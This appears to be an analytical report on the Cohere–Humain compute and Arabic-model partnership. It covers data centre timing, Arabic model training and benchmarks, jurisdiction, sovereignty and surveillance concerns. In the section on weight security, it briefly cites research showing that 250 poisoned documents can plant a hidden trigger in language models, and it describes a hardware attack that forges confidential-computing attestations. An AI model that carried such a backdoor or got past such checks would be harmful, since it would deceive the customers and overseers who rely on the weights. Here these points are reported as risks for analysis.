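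A direct hit on the building or its power supply would be far worse, since Cohere's GPUs may all be in one place and replacing them could take most of a year. Humain can reduce the danger by choosing a site away from the Gulf coast, but Cohere can do little except keep copies of its work elsewhere.

### Signs that the date is being met

The dates below are calculated backwards from 31 December 2027, allowing about three months to install and test the computers. All are estimates except the American customer's date and those for Humain's cloud.

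- **By March 2027:** Humain or Cohere names a site where construction is already well advanced. If the site is Al-Saad or a later MIS building, the full 50 MW will almost certainly be late.
- **By about April 2027:** Humain announces a chip order for Cohere, or a US approval large enough to cover one.
- **June to August 2027:** Humain switches on the American customer's 50 MW and the 20 MW for its own cloud. This will be the best test, because they need the same kinds of building, chip and licence as Cohere's machines. If Humain is six months late with them, Cohere's would probably slip to 2028 as well.
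- **By September 2027:** The building has its permanent power supply and working cooling. MIS, as a listed company, may report the completion of its first 50 MW to the Saudi exchange, which would be more reliable than a Humain press release.
- **By October 2027:** The first GPU racks arrive.
- **By December 2027:** Cohere confirms that it has accepted the machines and started using them, and gives the number of megawatts.

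## What would the sovereign and Arabic-language models be?

The joint models will most likely be versions of Cohere's existing models that the partners train further on Arabic text, much of it from Humain. This is an inference from what each company has built before, because neither has given the models' names, sizes, release dates or licences.

Gad's account of the release lists three kinds of model. An Arabic-language foundation model would read and write Arabic on any subject. A domain-adapted model would specialise in one field, such as Saudi labour law or oilfield maintenance. A special-purpose model would do one job and could be much smaller. A bank's call centre might use a special-purpose model to transcribe a complaint, an Arabic foundation model to summarise it, and a model adapted to banking rules to draft the reply. "Sovereign" refers to who controls a model rather than how it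 is designed, so any of the three could be sovereign.

According to Middle East AI News, Humain already uses its own Arabic model, ALLaM, for internal work, for product development and on its Horizon computers, where the model has to run on the device. The Cohere announcement was the first hint that Humain would add new Arabic models.

### Why Arabic is hard for models built mainly on English

Arabic-language models have much less text to learn from than English ones. When the Saudi data authority SDAIA built its ALLaM model, it had about 4 trillion tokens of usable English text and 270 billion of natural Arabic, about a fifteenth as much (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024, *ALLaM*). It doubled the Arabic by machine-translating English text.

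Most of that text is also in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. In conversation, people usually speak one of roughly 30 regional dialects, which differ in vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation and have no standard spelling. Many people also type their dialect in Latin letters, and office workers mix English terms into Arabic sentences.

One Arabic word can express what takes several words in English. For example, *wasayaktubunaha* means "and they will write it". It has ten letters in Arabic script, and a tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) built mainly for English may split it into as many as ten tokens. A tokeniser with a good Arabic vocabulary might need three. *Jais 3*, a November 2026 report on a family of Arabic models from Abu Dhabi, gives an average for real text of 4.17 tokens per Arabic word with an older OpenAI tokeniser and 1.86 with the models'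 own. A model that can read 128,000 tokens at once would therefore hold about 31,000 Arabic words with the first tokeniser and 69,000 with the second. It would also do more than twice as much computing per word with the first, because it processes text token by token.

Arabic writing usually leaves out short vowels as well. The letters *ktb* can mean "he wrote", "it was written" or "books", and the model has to infer the meaning from the rest of the sentence.

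Dialect causes a different kind of error. In an example from Cohere (2026), an employee speaking Gulf Arabic says *ana abghi aqaddim talab annual leave* ("I want to submit an annual leave request"). Whisper, OpenAI's speech model, transcribes this as *ana urid an aqaddim talab annual leave*. The meaning is the same, but Whisper has replaced the Gulf word for "want" with the formal one and added a particle that formal grammar requires. The standard measure for speech models, word error rate, divides the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number of words spoken. This transcript has two errors for six spoken words, a rate of 33%. The changes would not matter to a manager reading the request, but a company that analyses complaints or keeps records of calls may need the speaker's actual words.

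### How a developer adapts a model

A developer usually builds an Arabic-language model by taking a finished general model and continuing its next-word training on Arabic text. If the tokeniser handles Arabic badly, the developer first adds Arabic tokens to its vocabulary, as SDAIA did for the ALLaM models it built on Meta's Llama 2.

This continued training uses the most computing of the steps, but far less than building the original model. The largest Jais 3 model has 375 billion weights. Its developers trained it on about 200 billion additional tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the general model they started from. The main stage took 76,900 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s, an older chip than Humain is now ordering. Humain's current cloud, which has power for about 480 newer GPUs, could complete this stage in a week if it had no other customers.

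So the Arabic models don't need the 50 MW, and the partners don't have to wait until the end of 2027 to start work on them. The Saudi capacity matters far more for the general models that Cohere would build first and then adapt. Training a large Arabic model from scratch would take much more computing, but nothing in the announcement suggests that the partners will do this.

Finding enough good text is harder. Natural Arabic web pages and literature made up only 19% of the Jais 3 training mix, while translated and synthetic sources made up 44%. Another quarter repeated material from the original model's training, because a model trained only on new material tends to lose what it learned earlier.

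Cleaning the text requires people who read Arabic. One of the Jais team's automatic filters threw out 22% of the articles from a news source because it treated acronyms such as CNN as shouting. Another rejected more than half of a collection of hadith (sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad) because it did not recognise common words written with their vowel marks. Careful selection of text can improve a model, at least in small experiments. In *AQL-Lite* (2026), continued training on a billion tokens of raw Arabic web text did not improve the model, while the same quantity of curated text raised its average on four Arabic benchmarks by 3.5 points. Updating only part of the model gave 94% of the benefit of updating all of it, in about half the time.

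The next step is instruction training, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good answers. The Jais 3 developers used 22 million examples, many of them synthetic. But SDAIA cut its collection from 12 million to about 6 million after stricter checks, and test scores stayed about the same. The developers of Fanar, an Arabic model family from Qatar, removed nearly half of their examples, according to *Fanar 2.0* (2026).

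Developers then train the model on preferences. In the original form of this method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. SDAIA and Cohere both used a simpler method, direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model's weights directly from pairs of better and worse answers. This method needs little computing but requires careful human work. SDAIA collected 25,854 human-checked examples, and found in early experiments that quality suffered when as little as 0.1% of the data was faulty.

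Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as solving mathematics problems or adding vowel marks to a sentence, needs fewer human judgements but more computing. The Jais developers, for example, had their models produce 16 answers to every prompt.

Testing the result also requires native speakers. For ALLaM, three evaluators judged each pair of answers and a fourth broke ties. Automatic tests are cheaper, but many contain mistakes. The Jais team used three AI models to audit 69,168 questions from Arabic benchmarks and removed 5.3% of them, including 18% of a medical test. One faulty question, translated from English, asks how many letters a child writes when she copies out the alphabet several times. The official answer is 130, which is five copies of the 26-letter English alphabet. Arabic has 28 letters, so an Arabic reader would answer 140.

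### Adapting a model to one field

To adapt a model to a specific domain, the developer follows the same steps with narrower material. For an oil company, the developer might continue training on maintenance reports and manuals, write example questions with the company's engineers, and have the engineers grade the model's answers. The text is often private, so the customer's cooperation matters more than the number of GPUs.

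Narrow training can damage a model's other abilities. In one Jais experiment, the developers used reinforcement learning to train a small model on instruction-following alone. Within 120 updates, its score on school-level arithmetic problems fell by about 13 percentage points, and later training in mathematics recovered only a little of the loss. A second model, trained on all the skills together, ended with about the same arithmetic score it started with. A developer adapting a model to Saudi banking would have the same reason to keep general material in the training data.

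The alternative is retrieval, in which software searches documents and gives the relevant passages to the model along with the question. Retrieval suits facts that change, such as regulations, because the customer can replace a document without retraining the model. Further training is better for teaching a field's vocabulary or a house style. Many of Cohere's customers already use its search models for retrieval, so the joint products will probably combine retrieval with further training.

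### What Humain brings

Humain's main contribution is probably data. More than 400 experts and 160 government organisations helped compile the text for ALLaM, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). Cohere, a Canadian company, could not easily assemble such a collection. But SDAIA gathered it, and nobody has said how much of it Humain may share with Cohere.

ALLaM was a strong model for its time. SDAIA built versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights from Llama 2, and another 7-billion version from scratch. In 2024 the largest scored 76% on ArabicMMLU, a set of school and university exam questions, while the Llama 2 model of the same size scored 41%. In SDAIA's human evaluation, the 13-billion version roughly tied with Command R+, a much larger Cohere model. In November 2026 a Jais model with 7 billion weights surpassed ALLaM's ArabicMMLU score with 85%, although its developers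 had removed faulty questions from the test.

The same report tested a 7-billion-parameter version of ALLaM against current models. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. Gemma is an open-weight general model from Google, and the bottom three models in the table are closed general models.

| Model | Exam questions (ArabicMMLU) | Checking claims against the Qur'an and hadith | Identifying dialects | UAE law | Arabic writing instructions |
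|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 71 | 78 | 43 | 61 | 19 |
| Jais 3 7B | 85 | 75 | 69 | 66 | 92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90 | 84 | 70 | 71 | 81 |
| Jais 3 375B | 89 | 82 | 71 | 71 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90 | 84 | 60 | 77 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96 | 72 | 74 | 78 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 74 | 70 | 81 | 84 |

ALLaM trails badly except on religious texts, where it beat both Gemini and GPT-5.6. That test has only 231 questions after the audit, and ALLaM led GPT-5.6 by ten. Humain may also have a better model than the one tested. Arabic Agentic AI, an anonymous website, lists a 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM as the company's flagship, and the benchmark comparisons here don't include it.

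ALLaM's score can vary widely with test design. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) turned an existing set of questions about Arab customs into short conversations. ALLaM picked the right reply 42% of the time in Standard Arabic and 40% in dialect, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the original questions, it scored 78% in the Jais team's test. One difference is that the Jais team had each model write an answer, while Al Kautsar and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each option. The lower score probably reflects the test format more than ALLaM's knowledge.

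ALLaM did better at translation in the same study. It scored 3.4 out of 5 for translating into dialect, the highest of the Arabic-centred models but below GPT-5's 4.5. GPT-5's lead may be exaggerated, because it was also the judge and scored its own translations higher than those written by native speakers, which it gave 3.9.

### What Cohere brings

Cohere brings larger general models, experience in adapting them for businesses, and recent work on Arabic speech. Its best-documented Arabic text model is Command R7B Arabic, a small open-weight model from early 2025. Alnumay, Barbet and colleagues (*Command R7B Arabic*, 2025) built it from Cohere's general Command R7B, using instruction and preference training instead of continued training on Arabic text.

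Annotators translated a set of instructions into Arabic and added two that make sense only in that language, such as putting a given number of vowel marks in the answer. Cohere used these to generate many more, then filtered the results with AI judges. It trained separate versions of the model for different skills and averaged their weights into one model.

The model's average over five Arabic tests rose from 65.8 to 69.3. Its instruction-following score rose by 11 points, but its ArabicMMLU score rose by only about one. This is expected, since instruction and preference training mostly change how a model uses its knowledge. To get a model that knows much more about Saudi Arabia, the partners would probably have to add the missing step, continued training on Arabic text, where Humain's data would be most useful.

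Command R7B Arabic is also limited to Standard Arabic, according to Cohere's release note. Al Kautsar and colleagues asked models to continue a conversation in the dialect of a particular country. A language-identification program recognised the right dialect in 19% of replies from Cohere's model and 36% of those from Humain's ALLaM. The figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest general models of 2025, were 45% and 51%. The program is strict, because neighbouring dialects share many words.

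The two companies' Arabic work already has one person in common, Yazeed Alnumay, who is listed as a core contributor to SDAIA's ALLaM and as an author of Cohere's report the following year.

Cohere released a speech model called Transcribe Arabic on 7 July 2026, two days before the Humain announcement. The model has 2 billion weights and runs on consumer hardware, and its licence lets anyone use and modify it. Cohere made it by training its general speech model further on dialects, professional vocabulary and mixed Arabic and English, so it is the closest thing yet to an example of the special-purpose models in the deal.

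Cohere reports an average word error rate of 25.9% for its model over six public test sets, compared with 28.3% for Meta's best model and 36.9% for Whisper. Native speakers preferred Cohere's model to Whisper in 96% of comparisons. On the full version of the annual leave request, it made three errors in 51 words, two of which came from splitting one dialect word in two.

Transcribe Arabic's error rate varied widely between test sets. It got about 6% of words wrong on one set of short recordings, 37% on SADA, a collection of Saudi speech, and 50% on conversations in eight dialects. Some of these errors are only spelling differences. On two test sets it did worse than the general Cohere model it came from, with 15.5% of words wrong against 8.7% on the cleaner recordings. Cohere's published figures seem to contain a mistake, because the six results average 25.2%, not 25.9%, but the difference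 is too small to change the ranking.

### The Japanese and Korean precedents

Cohere's work with Fujitsu and LG CNS, which Hemmadi mentions, is the closest precedent for the joint models. In 2024 Fujitsu released Takane, a Japanese version of Command R+ that it sells under its own brand. LG CNS, which builds computer systems for businesses, followed in 2025 with Korean models, the largest of which has 111 billion weights.

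In both cases Cohere supplied the base model and a large local company offered the resulting model to its own customers. Fujitsu advertised Takane at its launch as better at Japanese than any other model, but this was the seller's own claim and covered only the models of 2024. The commercial result is clearer, because both companies are now large customers of Cohere.

Humain could follow the same pattern and sell a Cohere-based Arabic model in Saudi Arabia. But Fujitsu and LG CNS had decades of relationships with corporate customers when they started, while Humain is less than two years old. Humain also has its own competing model, ALLaM. The partners might replace ALLaM, merge its data into a Cohere model, or keep it for small devices and use Cohere's models for business software.

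### Is a specialised Arabic model still worth building?

General questions in Standard Arabic probably don't require a model built mainly for Arabic. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were not, both beat the largest Jais model on ArabicMMLU. A Saudi ministry that refuses to send data abroad could run an open-weight general model such as Gemma 4 on its own machines today. Gemma beat the Jais model of similar size on eight of ten tests of Arab culture, religion and language. The Jais team ran these tests, so it had no reason to favour Gemma.

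The case for Arabic-language models is stronger when the models are small. The smallest Jais model, with 0.9 billion weights, scored 70% on ArabicMMLU, almost the same as ALLaM with 7 billion. A general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with about 2 billion weights, scored 63%. A small model can hold less knowledge, so its developer's choice of what to include matters more. Humain would benefit because its Horizon computers need a model that fits on a laptop.

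Specialised training can also improve specific behaviours. Every Jais 3 model beat the three closed models at following instructions about Arabic spelling, vowel marks and punctuation. The Jais team designed that test and used the same checking programs in training, which explains part of the lead. The Jais models' tendency to abstain rather than give a wrong answer is more useful to a business. On a set of factual questions in Arabic, they abstained on at least 68% of those they could not answer correctly, compared with under 2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. They answer fewer questions as a result, and a developer could train a general model to abstain in the same way.

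Law is a good candidate for domain adaptation because even the best model in the table got about a fifth of the questions on UAE law wrong. The largest Jais model did worse, so general training in Arabic is not enough. The partners would need legal texts, lawyers to mark the answers, and probably retrieval.

A government may also want to decide how a model handles sensitive subjects, which is a reason to commission one even if it is no better at Arabic than Gemini. SDAIA's preference data covered religion, human rights and Middle Eastern culture, and five of the six Jais models refuse more than 98% of harmful prompts on topics sensitive in the Arab region.

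On the evidence so far, the most useful joint models would be small or narrow, such as a speech model for Saudi dialects, a model for Humain's computers, or a version of Cohere's business software adapted to Saudi regulations. A large Arabic foundation model would attract more attention, but general models would probably overtake it within a year or two unless the partners kept retraining it.

Cohere will also face competition from Humain's work with other partners. Amazon's cloud business agreed in 2025 to help develop Arabic models, including ALLaM, according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025). Mistral AI's August agreement with Humain includes plans for frontier models that perform well in Arabic, and its early work on voice could compete with Transcribe Arabic.

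## Who would control the models, the data and the machines?

Humain would control the building and the machines, and Cohere would almost certainly keep control of its own models. The companies have not disclosed who would control the models they develop together. The United States would also have some control over the site through the chips. Divided control is normal in a rented data centre, but it is awkward for two companies that sell "sovereign" AI.

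Brookings (2026) recommends that countries map their dependence on others layer by layer, from energy and hardware to data and models. The table does this for the Humain site. The contract is not public, so several entries are inferred from how such arrangements usually work.

| Layer | Who holds it | Who else could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Humain and other companies under Saudi state control | The Saudi government |
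| Chips | Probably Humain | The US government, through export licences |
| Running the data centre | Humain and its contractors | The Saudi government |
| Weights of Cohere's own models | Almost certainly Cohere | Anyone with access to the machines |
| Weights of the joint models | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Training and customer data | Cohere or its customers | Saudi, Canadian and US authorities, by legal order |
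| Changing or stopping a model | Cohere, for its own models | Humain, by cutting off power, network or entry |

The Saudi state controls most of the physical infrastructure. Its sovereign wealth fund, PIF, owns about three-quarters of the Saudi Electricity Company and 51% of Humain. The crown prince chairs Humain and is also prime minister, so in a serious dispute with Cohere, both Humain and the government would answer to him.

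How much Humain could see would depend on the type of service. In a "bare metal" arrangement, Humain would hand over empty machines, Cohere would install its own software, and Humain's staff would only replace faulty parts. If Cohere instead used Humain's cloud software, Humain would also manage accounts, storage and job scheduling, and its administrators would have many more ways to reach the data.

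The US government probably could not switch off chips that were already running. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its GPUs contain no kill switches. The government could still refuse licences for replacement or additional chips, and Humain must keep meeting the security and reporting conditions of its existing approval.

### Which laws apply

Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, which companies have had to follow since September 2024, covers any processing of personal data inside the kingdom, so it would apply if Cohere handled a Canadian bank's customer records there. The law requires a legal basis for using personal data and restricts transfers abroad. But it lets a company disclose data to a public body for security purposes, to carry out another law or to satisfy a court. The regulator is SDAIA, the government agency that built Humain's ALLaM model.

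The law would do little to protect Cohere's weights, because they are not normally personal data. Cohere would have to rely on its contract and intellectual property law. Clifford Chance's *Deconstructing and achieving digital sovereignty for Europe* (2026) reports that some American cloud companies have promised European customers that they will contest government orders to hand over data. A similar promise from Humain would give less protection, because contesting an order would mean taking its controlling shareholder to court.

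The kingdom has proposed a way round this problem. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, under which some data centres in Saudi Arabia could operate under foreign law. These are sometimes called "data embassies". The draft has three versions:

- A private hub, which a foreign government uses for its own data.
- An extended hub, which a company operates under an agreement between the two governments.
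- A virtual hub, where a Saudi provider hosts customers' content under the law of a foreign country that the kingdom has approved.

The virtual hub would suit Cohere best, since Humain could run the building while Canadian courts had jurisdiction over the content. But the law was still a proposal at the end of 2025, and neither company has mentioned it in connection with their agreement. Cohere could not benefit from it until the kingdom enacted it and approved Canada. Even then, the machines would be in Saudi Arabia, and a later royal decree could change the law.

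US law can apply to the data as well as the chips. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a company within US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, even if it stores the data abroad. Clifford Chance notes that a foreign company can receive such an order if it has operations or representatives in the United States. Cohere has American offices, so it can receive an order for data it controls in Riyadh or Toronto. If an order covered personal data in Saudi Arabia, Cohere might have to break either Saudi or US law.

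The United States has also tried to control model weights directly. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including some trained abroad on American-designed chips. The Commerce Department dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. A 90-day run on Cohere's full Saudi capacity would exceed that threshold, so a revived rule could affect where Cohere may send a model trained there.

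Cohere is subject to Canadian law. Under the federal privacy act, a business remains responsible for personal information it sends to a contractor, and must use a contract or other means to secure comparable protection. A Canadian court can also order Cohere to produce records it controls abroad, but it could not easily force Humain to let Cohere's engineers into a building in Riyadh.

### The dispute over "sovereign"

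Three weeks before the Humain announcement, Cohere's chief executive complained that sellers often treat the word "sovereignty" as marketing, and proposed three strict tests for it (Gomez, 2026, *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*). The customer must be able to adapt the model and choose when to update it. The customer's data must sit on infrastructure inside the country that no third party can access or control. The customer must also be able to move the system elsewhere and keep it running if an outside supplier withdraws. Gomez wrote that "no amount of local hosting delivers sovereignty" where a provider keeps practical control.

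Gomez wrote these tests for governments and businesses that buy AI, but they can also be applied to Cohere as Humain's tenant.

| Test | Cohere on Humain's machines | A Saudi ministry running a joint model on its own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the model | Passes | Passes if the licence allows changes |
| Control of the data | Fails for Canadian or German data | Passes if no outsider has access |
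| Ability to carry on alone | Passes only if Cohere can find similar capacity elsewhere | Passes until it needs new chips or a better model |

The deal looks better for Saudi sovereignty than for Cohere's independence. Cohere asks governments to choose it so that they don't depend on a foreign power, and Canadian taxpayers are putting up to C$1.6 billion into the company partly for that reason. Critics could reasonably object that Cohere's largest known block of training machines would belong to a company controlled by an absolute monarchy and would run on chips that need American permission. The Saudi or American government could delay Cohere's next model. Customers who run today's model on their own servers would keep it but would have to wait for its successor.

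Gomez's own statements strengthen the objection. In the same article, he warned about "autocratic nations" exporting influence through state-backed models. In an interview for *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026), he said that domestically controlled infrastructure comes first and that nobody should build a system with "a single point of failure". The immediate cause of his concern was a US decision in June to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

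He also partly answered Nolan. Few countries can afford every layer, he said, so they need several partners and should back a small number of "champions". Humain fits his description of a national infrastructure champion, but he was talking about democracies pooling their resources through trusted partnerships, and Saudi Arabia is not a democracy. In February, Canada and Germany formally created such a partnership, the Sovereign Technology Alliance, for what the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) calls "trusted partners".

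Cohere can also point to the computing it is adding in Canada, which is a good reply in the long run but a weaker one for 2028. The C$1.7 billion it has promised to spend by 2030 is enough to rent between 7,000 and 15,000 GPUs at the rates used earlier. If Cohere lost the Saudi site, a training run planned for 90 days on 16,000 GPUs would take a little over three months on 15,000 and almost seven on 7,000. These estimates assume the Canadian GPUs are in one place and free for training. Much of the spending may also come after 2028. Some of the Canadian capacity is still within foreign reach, because CoreWeave, which supplies part of it, is an American company.

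Dividing work between sites addresses concerns about customers' data better than concerns about the model. Cohere can keep Canadian data at Merritt and European data with Schwarz Group's cloud company, StackIt, through which it plans to sell a sovereign service, according to The Logic. A bank with a private deployment would send nothing to Saudi Arabia. But the model cannot be divided this way. If Cohere trains its next Command model in Saudi Arabia, customers in Ottawa and Berlin will run weights that came from a Saudi data centre.

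Those customers may ask whether someone could have tampered with the weights. Cohere can publish a digital fingerprint of the finished file so that customers can confirm that nobody altered it afterwards, but the fingerprint would not reveal interference during training. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed in October 2025 that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion weights. An intruder at the Saudi site would still have to get such documents past Cohere's checks, so the risk is remote for most businesses, though a defence ministry might take it more seriously.

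The last reply is that the joint models are supposed to be sovereign for Saudi Arabia, not Canada. Cohere usually uses the word this way, but the reply does not answer the objection, because the companies tied the 50 MW to Cohere's own foundation models, and the Arabic models need only a small fraction of that capacity. "Sovereign for Saudi Arabia" also means controlled by the Saudi state, which may not reassure the people who use the models.

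Brookings offers a more forgiving standard, "managed interdependence", in which a country accepts that it will depend on others but reduces the risk by using several suppliers. By this standard, a Saudi data centre helps Cohere if an American or Canadian supplier fails. It does less to reduce Cohere's dependence on the United States, because the chips would still be American. Mistral AI, Cohere's main rival in selling independence from American and Chinese developers, has made a similar compromise, though it has so far agreed only to explore using Humain's data centres.

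### Would the German safeguards apply in Saudi Arabia?

In announcing its merger agreement with Aleph Alpha in September, Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". It has described in more detail its commitments to keep headquarters, research centres and leadership roles in both Canada and Germany, and to turn Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office into a research centre. Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, reported that the companies expected to close the deal before the end of the year.

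The German government plans to add its own safeguard by buying a stake in Cohere, with far-reaching special rights, for a symbolic one euro, as Knauth (2026) reported in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* on 26 November. The finance ministry has approved the purchase, and the government is considering a larger one. A spokesperson for the digital ministry said the arrangement gives Germany "concrete governance guarantees". Under these guarantees, Cohere would help make Germany more competitive in AI and protect jobs, research and investment there.

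The arrangement resembles a "golden share", a small holding that lets a government veto certain decisions. Governments typically use one to stop a foreign takeover or the relocation of a headquarters. If the German rights work this way, Berlin might be able to block a sale of Cohere to Saudi investors, or a transfer of Aleph Alpha's technology to Humain. Renting computers in Riyadh would probably not trigger a veto. But the German government has not published the full list of rights, and one of them could cover where Cohere stores or trains its models.

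In April, Cohere's chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) that the company would commit to working with European infrastructure and maintain Europe's sovereignty requirements. The promise covers services in Europe, so Cohere could keep it while training models in Saudi Arabia.

German ministries could have more influence as customers than as shareholders. A tender could require a supplier to train and store its models only in approved countries, and Cohere would have to avoid using the Saudi site for any product it supplied under that tender. Some buyers may already doubt Cohere's European credentials. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* questioned whether a company with 90% Canadian ownership counts as European sovereign AI.

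### How safe would the weights be?

A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking, bribing staff and tampering with hardware. RAND concluded that no developer could yet reliably protect weights from the most capable states. A host state would have an advantage over other attackers because it could enter the data centre.

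Cohere can reduce this risk with confidential computing, which recent Nvidia GPUs support. Cohere would encrypt the weights before sending them to Saudi Arabia. Each machine would then use a secret key built into its chips to sign a report on the software it was running. Cohere's server in Canada would check the report and release the decryption key only if nobody had changed the software. The machine would decrypt the weights in a protected area that the data centre's administrators cannot read.

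Physical access weakens this protection. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, they could forge the reports that Nvidia's system relies on. Humain may install machines with different processors, on which the attack might not work. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against someone who can open the server, so Cohere would also want its own guards, cameras and sealed racks.

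The loss would be mainly commercial. Cohere already puts finished models on customers' servers and publishes the weights of some, so it has accepted more exposure than a developer that keeps its weights private. Cohere's most valuable assets in Saudi Arabia would be unreleased models, training data and records of which experiments had worked. It could partly protect the data and records by sending only the data each run needs and deleting it afterwards.

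### Surveillance and censorship

A security service could use the kind of business AI that Cohere sells. Speech models turn recorded calls into searchable text, and language models can sort millions of messages by subject or opinion. A better model for Saudi dialects would do both jobs more accurately. Saudi agencies could do this without the deal, since Cohere's Transcribe Arabic is openly licensed and they can already use it without permission.

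Saudi Arabia has a documented record of watching and punishing its critics:

- In 2018 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, concluded with "high confidence" that Pegasus spyware had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Quebec. It linked the spyware's operator to Saudi Arabia.
- In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors said he had passed on information about the accounts of government critics.
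- In 2023 a Saudi court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over his posts and YouTube activity. His two accounts on X had ten followers between them, according to Human Rights Watch. An appeal court later replaced the sentence with 30 years in prison.

All three cases predate Humain, and none involved a Cohere model. But they show that the state has sought access to private accounts, once through an employee of a foreign technology company, and that it has punished people who had almost no audience. Language models can read such accounts much faster and more cheaply than officials can.

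Preference training could introduce censorship into a joint model, because the same ordinary method that teaches a model to refuse to help with a bomb can teach it to refuse to discuss a political prisoner. Saudi Arabia's Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 would add pressure to censor political topics, since it provides for up to five years in prison for producing online material that harms public order or religious values. If Humain makes the joint model available, outsiders could test for censorship by asking it and Cohere's general model the same political questions.

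The companies' published rules offer limited protection. Cohere's usage policy prohibits using its models to violate people's privacy, but a Saudi agency could argue that its surveillance is lawful. Enforcement is harder still, because Cohere has told customers that it cannot remotely access a fully isolated deployment or revoke the service, as Nolan reported. This protects a Canadian hospital from a foreign government, but it would also prevent Cohere from detecting or stopping abuse by a Saudi ministry. Cohere's best chance to impose limits is before delivery, when it can decline a customer or refuse to adapt a model for a particular task. Saudi Arabia's SDAIA has issued AI ethics principles that mention privacy and fairness, but they are only guidance, and SDAIA is part of the government they would need to restrain.

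No major rights group appears to have published a detailed objection to the Cohere agreement. Rights groups have mostly criticised Saudi technology projects in general. In 2021 Access Now, a digital rights organisation, and more than 30 other signatories asked Google to halt a planned cloud region in Saudi Arabia. Human Rights Watch and others made a similar request to Microsoft in 2023. In 2024 Human Rights Watch published a report on abuses it linked to PIF, which later founded Humain.

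Critics of the cloud regions complained that the authorities could obtain customers' data from servers in the kingdom. That complaint would apply to Cohere if it hosted customers there, but much less if it only trained models. The objection to PIF concerns the choice of partner, so it applies however Cohere uses the machines. The joint models raise a problem that a cloud region does not, because Cohere would help decide what a state-owned company's AI can do and which topics it will not discuss. Google said it had commissioned a human rights assessment of its Saudi plans but did not publish it in full. Neither Cohere nor Humain appears to have announced one for theirs.

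## Is the deal a sign of closer Canada–Gulf investment ties?

The deal shows that Canada and Saudi Arabia are on much better terms than they were a few years ago, but it is weak evidence of closer investment ties. Cohere will use computers in Saudi Arabia and most likely pay for them, and neither company announced any Saudi investment in Canada. The headline of Fitzgerald's article in The National says that Canada's Gulf investment ties "deepen" with the agreement, and the article's summary links the deal to earlier investment announcements from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. Unlike Humain, those two governments promised to put money into Canada.

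### From the 2018 break to the 2026 visit

In 2018 Justin Trudeau's government criticised Saudi Arabia's justice system and its treatment of women, and called on it to "immediately release" human rights activists. Riyadh withdrew its ambassador and expelled Canada's, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Carney in Saudi Arabia seeking economic partnership amid human rights concerns* (2026). It also suspended new trade and investment and recalled thousands of Saudi students, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Canada's Carney defends his visit to Saudi Arabia and slams criticism from* (2026). Existing trade in oil and armoured vehicles continued, according to Desai and Fenton (2026) in *Gulf billionaire dictators are looking to cash in on Mark Carney’s investment*.

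The two governments appointed ambassadors again in May 2023 and agreed to move past the dispute. Saudi Arabia's then investment minister, Khalid Al-Falih, later took a delegation to Ottawa, where the two countries opened talks on an investment treaty and revived a joint economic commission, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Riyadh, Ottawa Launch Foreign Investment Agreement and Reactivate Joint Commission*. In January 2026 Canada's trade minister, Maninder Sidhu, led a business delegation to Saudi Arabia and announced about C$600 million in commercial agreements.

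Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman invited Prime Minister Mark Carney in the spring, and Carney was in Jeddah from 8 to 10 July, the first visit by a Canadian prime minister in 26 years. The two governments held an investment forum there on 9 July, and Humain and Cohere announced their agreement the same day.

### What else the visit produced

Canadian and Saudi companies and institutions signed 13 commercial agreements and memorandums worth more than C$1 billion ($710 million), according to the Prime Minister of Canada's release on the visit. The engineering firms Hatch and AtkinsRéalis were among the signatories. As described in the release, Canadian firms and colleges would work in Saudi Arabia on mines, roads, railways, hospital technology and job training. Canada would be selling the kingdom services rather than assets in Canada.

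The release lists the Cohere deal separately from the 13, as one of two further partnerships on which the parties had made progress. The Canadian government therefore did not count it towards the C$1 billion, perhaps because the companies had disclosed no price or had not yet signed a final contract. The other partnership is between BlackBerry and Aramco Digital, which had only begun discussions. The release also repeats the companies' cautious wording that Humain "will designate" the 50 megawatts.

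The two governments signed a memorandum on energy, covering possible Saudi involvement in Canadian natural gas projects, and another on AI investment and skills. They agreed to set up a council led by their foreign ministers and to finish a memorandum on defence. They also opened talks on a double-taxation agreement, which would stop both countries from taxing the same profit.
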